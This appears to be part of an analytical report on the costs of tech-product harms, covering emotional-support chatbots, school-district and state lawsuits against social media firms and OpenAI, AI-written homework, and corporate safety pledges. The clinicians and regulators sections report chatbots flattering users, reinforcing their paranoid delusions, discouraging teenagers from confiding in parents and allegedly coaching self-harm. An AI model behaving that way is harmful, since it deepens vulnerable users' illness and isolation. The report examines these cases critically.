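Many people use these products because they can't get other help. In the United States, 3 in 10 adults and as many as 1 in 5 teenagers and young adults use digital tools for mental health, a category that includes chatbots, according to surveys cited in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for several months. Participants valued the chatbots for being cheap, immediately available and nonjudgmental. One had turned down therapy because "I can't pay the $200", while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. The paper also cites an average wait of 48 days for mental health services.

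The same people described becoming dependent on the chatbot and getting a one-sided view of their problems. The researchers attribute this partly to the chatbots' design, including constant validation and the lack of anything that helps a user stop. They didn't compare these chatbots with ones designed differently, so their study describes how people experience dependence but can't show how much of it a different design would prevent. It also included only people who used chatbots at least weekly, which leaves out anyone who tried one and gave up.

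*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found a similar mixture in 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. Some wrote that companion chatbots comforted them or let them practise difficult conversations. Others described emotional dependence and damage to their schoolwork and friendships. The researchers used software to guess the writers' ages and searched for words linked to attachment and distress, so we can't tell from the posts which experience is more common.

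These benefits are a reason to be cautious about making a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, as ChatGPT for Teens does. The harms that remain unmeasured include people letting friendships lapse and putting off seeking help.

### School districts against social media companies

Schools have put the most precise figures on their costs, because they are suing to recover them. Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 US school districts claim social media companies designed addictive products and left schools to deal with the resulting anxiety, distraction and bad behaviour. The companies deny this. The first test case came from Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district with about 1,600 students. Its claims appear in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District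 Court for the Northern District of California.

| What the district claimed | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phone holders, monitoring software and educational programmes | $62,330 | Spending, multiplied by the share that staff attributed to social media |
| Damage linked to a TikTok challenge | $2,183 | The same |
| Teachers' and other staff's time | $2.2–3.0 million | A survey of teachers and a sworn statement by the technology director |
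| Total sought, including a 15-year mental health programme | More than $60 million | Mostly an expert's plan for the future |

The district spent less than $65,000 in cash. Nearly all of its past losses were working hours that it would have paid for anyway, though those hours were still a loss if teachers would otherwise have spent them teaching. The district's budget is $20–25 million a year, so if the claim for staff time covers ten years, it comes to a little over 1 per cent of the district's spending in that period.

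To value that time, an expert asked teachers how many minutes social media took from their teaching on a typical day in various periods since 2014. Few people can remember that accurately after ten years, and the teachers' answers may have been influenced by news coverage of the problem and perhaps by knowing about the lawsuit. Administrators gave higher estimates. Superintendent Phillip Watts testified that social media took about 20 per cent of his working time, and a former high school principal said it took at least half of her two assistants' time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). Administrators handle the worst incidents, so their share is probably much larger than a typical teacher's.

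Meta settled in May 2026 for $9 million. Snap and TikTok paid $8 million each, and YouTube paid just over $2 million and agreed to train teachers to use its videos in class. The total of about $27 million is at least nine times the past losses the district claimed. The companies were avoiding the risk of a much larger verdict in a case that lawyers would have used to value more than a thousand others, so the total doesn't show that they caused that much damage. Two more districts, in Tucson and Charleston, are due to go to trial on 8 February 2027, according to K-12 Dive.

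The lawsuit only loosely ties these costs to particular design choices. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred claims over many features, including recommendation algorithms, endless feeds and the lack of a block during school hours. The districts could still sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls, obstacles to deleting an account and the lack of good opt-in time limits. They could not sue over the lack of default time limits, although the experience with Take a Break suggests that an opt-in limit would have reached very few students.

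The teachers' survey covered social media as a whole, so it can't show how much time each feature took up. Gonzalez Rogers let the case go ahead because Kentucky law requires only that a company's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm. A jury could have inferred this from the evidence, but that inference would be much weaker than a measurement. Even if a better time limit had kept students off Instagram during lessons, some would have played games or texted instead.

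The district did have evidence that the companies could have built stronger tools. TikTok's Chinese version, Douyin, had a "forced rest" feature that the American version lacked. Parents were using Instagram's controls on only 0.38 per cent of young people's accounts. As early as 2015, a Meta employee wrote that the company should optimise for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk". The message ended with a smiley face and may have been partly a joke, but it shows that the employee was thinking about use during lessons. Neither this evidence nor the district's claim for past losses puts a value on what students failed to learn while they were on their phones in class.

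### Teachers and AI-written homework

Teachers used to be able to treat a well-written paragraph about a short story's theme as decent evidence that a student had read the story. Now the student may have pasted the question into a chatbot, as Fortune (2026) explained.

In June 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 UK teachers for Bett, an education technology exhibition. Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* that in the four weeks before the survey, 57 per cent of secondary teachers had suspected a pupil of using AI for submitted work when this wasn't allowed. Over the past year, 76 per cent thought they had graded AI-generated work. These figures measure suspicion, and teachers can both miss AI use and suspect pupils who didn't use it.

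Schools may also have to change how they assess pupils. Only 4 per cent of the teachers would keep extended-writing coursework exactly as it is, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. The largest group, 30 per cent, would keep it but add better detection software, and 29 per cent would replace it with supervised writing in class. Supervised writing takes lesson time, and detection software can wrongly flag an honest pupil's work.

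Teachers also gain from AI. Among those in the YouGov survey who used it for work, 51 per cent said it had reduced their workload and 9 per cent said it had added to it. Regular users most often reported saving one or two hours a week. In the United States, teachers who use AI at least weekly reported saving an average of 5.9 hours a week, according to Gallup. Both figures are teachers' own estimates. Most of the British users said they still worked as many hours as before, because other tasks filled the time.

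Nobody appears to have measured how many hours teachers spend checking whether pupils wrote their own work. But a teacher who marks 60 essays a week and spends two extra minutes on each wondering who wrote it would lose two hours, as much as many British teachers save by using AI. Teachers who rarely use AI might lose this time without saving any. In surveys described in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand*, teachers and parents who used AI less were more worried about it, including about the extra burden of working out whose work they were reading.

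Most of this burden comes from chatbots' basic ability to write good prose, so it depends less on a design choice than flattery does. A developer could reduce it by putting a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) in its chatbot's text. But pupils could still rewrite the text or switch to a chatbot without one, so a company acting alone would help teachers only a little and might lose customers.

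### Clinicians

Psychiatrists have begun to treat people whose delusions involve a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation named after a disorder in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. For example, a user suggests that his coworkers are plotting against him, and the chatbot, trained on ratings that reward agreement, treats the idea as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and writes more about the plot. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, so it now has more paranoid text to agree with.

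The researchers simulated 300 such conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. This shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a model, but a person might break the loop by getting bored, talking to a friend or noticing that the chatbot agrees with everything. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, to imitate what might happen after a very long conversation.

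Two of the researchers who treat patients in British clinics say they have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania. They don't say how many people, and acknowledge that it is difficult to infer causation from such reports. Chatbots have not been proven to cause psychosis or suicide in people who would otherwise have been well. It is more plausible, though also unproven, that they can worsen an existing illness or delay treatment.

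Collecting more cases alone would not settle this. A case series, which describes a number of similar patients, has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Health records cover far more patients but contain only what clinicians wrote down. If chatbots played a part in the delusions of 10 per cent of patients, and clinicians asked one patient in 20 about chatbots, a search of the records might find only 0.5 per cent. A rise in recorded cases could then mean only that more clinicians had started to ask. Surveys of clinicians can also mislead, because those who have seen a striking case are more likely to reply.

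Researchers could learn more by comparing patients' chat logs with the dates their symptoms began. They could also study the effects of sudden changes in the product. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, and nearly all users switched at about the same time. If flattery had been causing many crises, hospitals should have seen fewer new chatbot-related cases in the following months, provided they were already asking every patient about chatbots in the same way.

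Asking patients about chatbot use is new work for clinicians, and patients may not raise the subject themselves. NPR described a woman named Rottenberg who had confided only in ChatGPT. Her mother learned of the conversation months after Rottenberg's death, when a friend looked through her laptop. It ran to nearly 1,800 pages, which would take a clinician 30 hours to read at a page a minute. A routine question takes far less time. At two minutes each, asking 500 new patients a year would take about 17 hours in total. There don't appear to be any published figures on how much time clinicians spend on either task.

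Some clinicians now also help companies decide how a chatbot should reply. More than 170 contributed to OpenAI's October 2025 update by writing ideal answers, rating the chatbot's replies or giving advice. When they judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A company can therefore follow expert advice and still produce answers that many other experts would reject.

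Chatbots may also relieve clinicians of some work. Half of the world's countries have 13 or fewer mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to figures cited by Weilnhammer and colleagues, so most people who want to talk about their problems will never see one. Some participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues said chatbots helped them put their feelings into words, which could make an appointment more productive. But someone who relies on a chatbot for a year before seeing a clinician may arrive much sicker. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

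### Regulators

Dohnány and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots are exempt from the rules for medical software because their makers don't market them as medical products. Regulators therefore often start work only after someone reports harm, and must then find out what the company knew and tested.

In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety. The Associated Press asked a dozen state attorneys general for details, but none had replied when *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) was published. OpenAI said it would respond constructively and that it already had measures to protect its customers.

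Eight states sued OpenAI in October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts, and Iowa's attorney general also accused OpenAI of hurting children and lying to the public. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests its products.

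Some of these allegations concern product design more directly than others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told the chatbot, a behaviour OpenAI can test for and train away. An allegation about misleading statements could succeed even if the product were as safe as possible. The states also blame OpenAI for AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, which has little to do with keeping users engaged.

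The incidents may all date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and in October Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Someone therefore has to test the product again after each major change, and advocacy groups and universities now do much of that testing.

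Government staff also do some of this work. Five of the six researchers behind the study by Liao and colleagues work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They built their own test because they could find none that compared companion apps with general chatbots under the same conditions. Their results describe the products as they were between May and July 2026, and companies can change a model without announcing it. Liao and colleagues also note that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in 2025 into harm that companion chatbots may do to children, and that the European Commission's research centre began studying young people's use of chatbots in July 2026.

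Neither the states nor these agencies appear to have published how much staff time or money they have spent on this work. As an illustration, if each of the eight states assigned five people to its case for three years, the cases would take 120 person-years of work. At $200,000 per person per year, that would be $24 million. Some of that work would be duplicated, since each state has to prove many of the same facts in its own court.

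States can recover such costs if they win or settle. Meta's settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 was worth $18 billion, 750 times the sum in this example. The work also gives a state access to internal documents, which can help it write better rules. But the money arrives years later, if at all, and in the meantime the lawyers and investigators on the OpenAI case can't do other consumer protection work, such as pursuing scammers.

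## What changed when law, liability or pay changed

If safety features lose because companies bear little of the harm, they should lose less often when courts, regulators or pay committees make companies bear more of it. Comparing what companies did before and after several recent changes gives a rough test of this. These comparisons have no control group, and usually more than one thing changed at once.

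### Two verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for negligently designing products that contributed to a girl's mental health problems. The jury awarded damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, according to Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. Both sums are small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If Meta lost 3,000 of them at $4.2 million each, it would owe $12.6 billion. New Mexico also won before a jury and obtained judgments of more than $900 million. Meta is challenging both results.

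YouTube settled the next individual case in June (CNA, *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial*, 2026). Meta settled the states' case in Oakland on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, and admitted no wrongdoing. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts called unlikely if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

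The published totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion because they cover different things. PPC Land (2026) added up the amounts in the consent judgment, the court order that contains the deal.

| Part of the payment | Amount | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten annual instalments | $11.66 billion | Yes |
| Older privacy claims (the Cambridge Analytica affair) | $0.46 billion | Yes |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion | Yes |
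| Ten further instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if rivals accept similar terms |
| Total for 47 states, Washington DC and three territories | $17.21 billion | $12.19 billion of it |

Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Including that settlement brings the total to roughly the $18 billion that Meta (2026) announced.

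A guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion is about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That is small, though it is four times the share of revenue that Meta had allowed its advertiser-vetting team to cost it. Because the guaranteed money is paid over time, it is worth about $9 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, or 16 days of revenue. Florida, which is still suing, accused the other states of settling for "peanuts", according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026).

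The payments alone therefore give Meta little reason to change its products. The threat of further cases may give it more reason, because the settlement does not resolve claims by individuals and school districts.

### Features that had lost before

Meta must now provide several features that, according to former staff and the company's opponents, it had rejected, weakened or left for users to find.

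| Feature | Earlier history | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to stop scrolling | Opt-in from 2021, on by default for teenagers from 2024 | A notice after 15 minutes and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes, on by default |
| Like counts | Meta allegedly gave up a plan to hide them because it hurt core metrics | Hidden from teenagers unless a parent agrees |
| Beauty filters | Allegedly restored in 2020 to protect growth; Meta says it has since blocked the surgery filters for teenagers | Cosmetic surgery and extreme makeup filters blocked for teenagers |
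| Private accounts | Allegedly rejected in 2020 because of growth | Meta says it will keep them as the default |

The strictest new terms limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block their access from midnight to 6 am. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Time spent on messages or on videos of 22 minutes or longer doesn't count towards the daily limit. The limit applies to all of a teenager's accounts combined, including those that Meta's software flags as suspected matches.

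Meta must also get better at identifying teenagers. If it uses commercial age checks, it has a year to ensure that it mistakes no more than 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 10 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, for adults. If it builds its own system, it gets looser targets and more time. The internal document that the school districts quoted said that 30 to 40 per cent of teenagers were registered as adults, so meeting these targets could protect far more people than any single new feature.

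In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that many of the settlement's terms overlap with what Meta already claimed to offer and with laws that some states have already passed. A feed without personalised recommendations, which EPIC considers the feature most likely to reduce compulsive use, is still opt-in. Take a Break's record suggests that few teenagers will choose it, although Meta must offer them the switch every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off.

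EPIC does see value in an enforceable minimum. Until August, Meta could have removed any of these protections after a disappointing A/B test. Now it would have to go back to court to remove them before the terms expire. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block last only five unless rivals adopt similar ones.

### How many teenagers the limit would stop

Many of the terms do not take effect until 2027, so there are no results yet. The closest thing to a measurement is a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which Spangler (2026) describes in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and colleagues used records of teenagers' past app use from a large American study of child development to work out what the new rules would have blocked.

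| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five major platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers affected by a two-hour daily limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time it would block on a heavy day | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users affected by the night block | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Time it would block on a very late night | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Even if the limit reduced use by 58 minutes every day for those 7.7 per cent of teenagers, average use across the whole group would fall by only about 4.5 minutes a day. The true figure should be lower, since their use is not heavy every day. This helps explain why Meta could accept the limit. For the same reason, the limit is a weak protection for most teenagers, though it may matter a lot to the heaviest users.

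The column for all five platforms probably overstates what wider adoption would achieve. Its figures appear to be based on a single two-hour daily limit across all five. Under the settlement's stricter second phase, Meta's two apps would share a two-hour limit and each rival would have its own one-hour limit, so a teenager could still spend five hours a day on the five platforms. Hale describes the letter's figures as an "outer limit" on how many teenagers the rules might affect.

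The projections also assume that teenagers won't respond by using something else. Meta's apps made up only 19.7 per cent of the group's time on the five platforms, so most of these teenagers already had alternatives.

### The clause about rivals

Meta owes the conditional $5.02 billion only if its competitors accept similar restrictions. The consent judgment names Snap, TikTok and YouTube, although Meta's public appeal mentioned only TikTok and YouTube. All three must accept a daily limit, a night block and age checks, either by settling with a state, by becoming subject to a law, or voluntarily with an outside auditor's certificate. The payment also depends on comparable payments by the competitors with annual profits above $10 billion, which presumably excludes Snap. If the conditions are never met in a state, Meta keeps that state's share.

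If they are met, Meta's own restrictions also tighten. The limit falls to one hour per app, the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am, and both last ten years.

On paper, Meta does better if its rivals refuse to join, because it saves $5 billion and keeps the looser limits, which it can drop after five years. Yet it published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join. Meta may believe it would lose more to unrestricted competitors than it would if they joined. Or it may have expected them to refuse and wanted credit for asking. The states may also have wanted the clause more than Meta did, since it gives them a financial reason to pursue the other companies.

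Platformer calls the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles the economists' example of two developers who would both test their products if each could be sure the other would too. Meta's stated reason, that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another", also fits. In the browser-extension experiment, people whose feeds had been filtered did spend more time on other sites. Competition may explain why Meta didn't accept a one-hour limit on its own, but Meta accepted the two-hour limit regardless of what its rivals do.

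Meta could also benefit commercially if its rivals had to follow the same rules. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, point out that the deal could lead to this while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

So far the clause has not worked. In September, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company would not join the Meta settlement. He said YouTube had invested heavily in protecting young users and already let parents set time limits (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*). He was defending opt-in tools, which very few parents were using on Instagram.

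TikTok made its own deal with Alabama a month after Meta's settlement. It pays $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller finds that TikTok copied some of Meta's wording but promised much less. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, a state that gives a competitor better terms for comparable claims must offer Meta the same treatment. Alabama signed both deals, so Meta could in principle ask for lighter terms there.

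States could instead pass laws restricting YouTube, but that may be difficult. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Virginia law that limited under-16s to one hour of social media a day, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment (Gairola, 2026, *Meta, YouTube, TikTok And Others Bag A Win*).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave a similar account of competition when it loosened its rules. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause the training or release of a model if the company lacked adequate safeguards for that model's dangers, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

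Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to Time by arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors went ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Perrigo, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and its plans for reducing them. It also said it would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

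Kaplan's argument is partly persuasive, because customers could move to a less careful developer. But a pause by one leading company could also put pressure on the others, or persuade a government that the danger is real. Anthropic's argument depends on these effects being small, which is hard to check because no leading developer has tried pausing.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision, and that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development.

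Anthropic could change its policy without asking anyone, but Meta needs a court's permission to loosen its time limit. The two cases fit the idea that a costly promise is more likely to survive if someone else can enforce it, though two companies facing such different risks are weak evidence. How much Anthropic's change has reduced safety is also unclear. To find out, an outsider would have to identify a model released after February that the old policy would have held back.

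### The UK Children's Code

Under Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, online services should put children's interests first and give them high privacy settings by default. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. A company that breaks the data protection law behind the code can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Wood (2024), in *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives*, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021, more than two and a half times the yearly average for the period.

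The timing of the changes in 2021 strengthens the case that the code mattered. Instagram made new under-16 accounts private by default in July. In August, YouTube announced that it would turn off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok said it would stop sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. All of this happened shortly before the deadline and before Frances Haugen's leaks caused an outcry that September. Meta had allegedly rejected private accounts for teenagers only a year earlier. The companies also faced pressure from American politicians, so the code was probably not the only cause.

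Counting announcements gives a new help page the same weight as a new default, and doesn't measure whether children were better off. Wood had also been a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code, so he has expert knowledge of it and perhaps a reason to favor it.

### Microsoft's logs and bonuses

Microsoft used to offer one safety feature, detailed logs showing who had opened which emails, only on its more expensive plans. In June 2023, the US State Department noticed in these logs that someone was reading its staff's email. The intruders, whom Microsoft linked to China, had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Victims without the logs were much less likely to discover the intrusion themselves.

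After criticism from customers and the government, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would include many of these logs in its standard plans. The change reached all US federal agencies in February 2024 and increased the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days. Customers can easily verify it by checking whether they have the logs. It also suggests that charging for the logs had been a commercial choice, since Microsoft could provide them to everyone within months.

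The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. By then, Russian hackers had also broken into the email of some of the company's senior leaders. In May 2024, Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress that a third of the individual performance portion of their annual bonuses would depend on security. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

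This is close to the remedy that staff in the interview studies wanted, but the sums were modest. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the breaches, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. A rising share price could easily outweigh any bonus he lost by neglecting security, unless a breach also lowered the share price.

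Since then, Microsoft has mostly measured its own effort. In April 2025, it reported that 5 of the 28 objectives in its security programme were nearly complete. Three months later, hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations' servers, after Microsoft's first fix had proved incomplete. The free logs produced a clear change, but the effect of the new pay rules is still unknown. The SharePoint attack doesn't show that the bonuses failed, because attackers were getting better and nobody knows how many attacks the programme prevented.

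### Speech, privacy and small companies

Requiring companies to provide safety features can also cause harm. A night block stops a 17-year-old from watching videos until 3 am, but it also stops them from posting about a protest at 1 am. Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the rules states would like to impose, and that settlements let states get similar results without giving affected users a chance to object. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that other observers share this worry. Meta agreed to the terms without its teenage users' consent. However, a parent can lift the block, and companies may lawfully limit their own services without any settlement.

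Protecting teenagers also requires finding out which users are teenagers. Under the settlement, Meta must give a teenager's account to new users who say they are adults if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days. Some adults will have to show their face or an identity document to avoid this. The settlement forbids Meta from using data collected solely for age checks for longer than it needs them. EPIC, which usually opposes collecting more personal data, supports age checks with such safeguards, but people who rely on anonymity may still prefer to leave.

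Large companies can bear these duties more easily than small ones. If an age-checking system cost $20 million a year to build, test and audit, it would take 0.01 per cent of Meta's revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. The clause on rivals partly allows for this, since it covers a new platform only once the platform has 5 million teenage users in the United States who average half an hour a day on it. The clause also excludes AI chatbots, so teenagers could move their time from Instagram to a companion app without affecting Meta's obligations.

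A company can also comply without making anyone safer. Yaël Eisenstat of the Cybersafety Research Center told PBS that her organisation had audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies and found that most fell short. Meta's new auditor should make this harder. Meta and a group of up to six attorneys general must agree on the choice of auditor, who will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it.

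But the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and its work lasts five years. The public will get summaries, but the full reports appear to be confidential, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix. Arturo Béjar, who testified against Meta at the trial, wants the company to be held to independent measurements of how much harm young people experience. Without such measurements, an auditor could confirm that every reminder appears on time even if teenagers dismiss them all.

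### Outside auditors for AI companies

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement follows voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

No verdict or settlement requires these audits, so a company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and political trouble, but not a judge's order. The audits could still help, but an auditor would need access to launch records, not just published policies, to check whether a company had held back a model when its testers objected, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. Meta's settlement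 reduces that risk by giving the states a say in choosing the auditor.

The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to hire the auditors who might check compliance with those standards.
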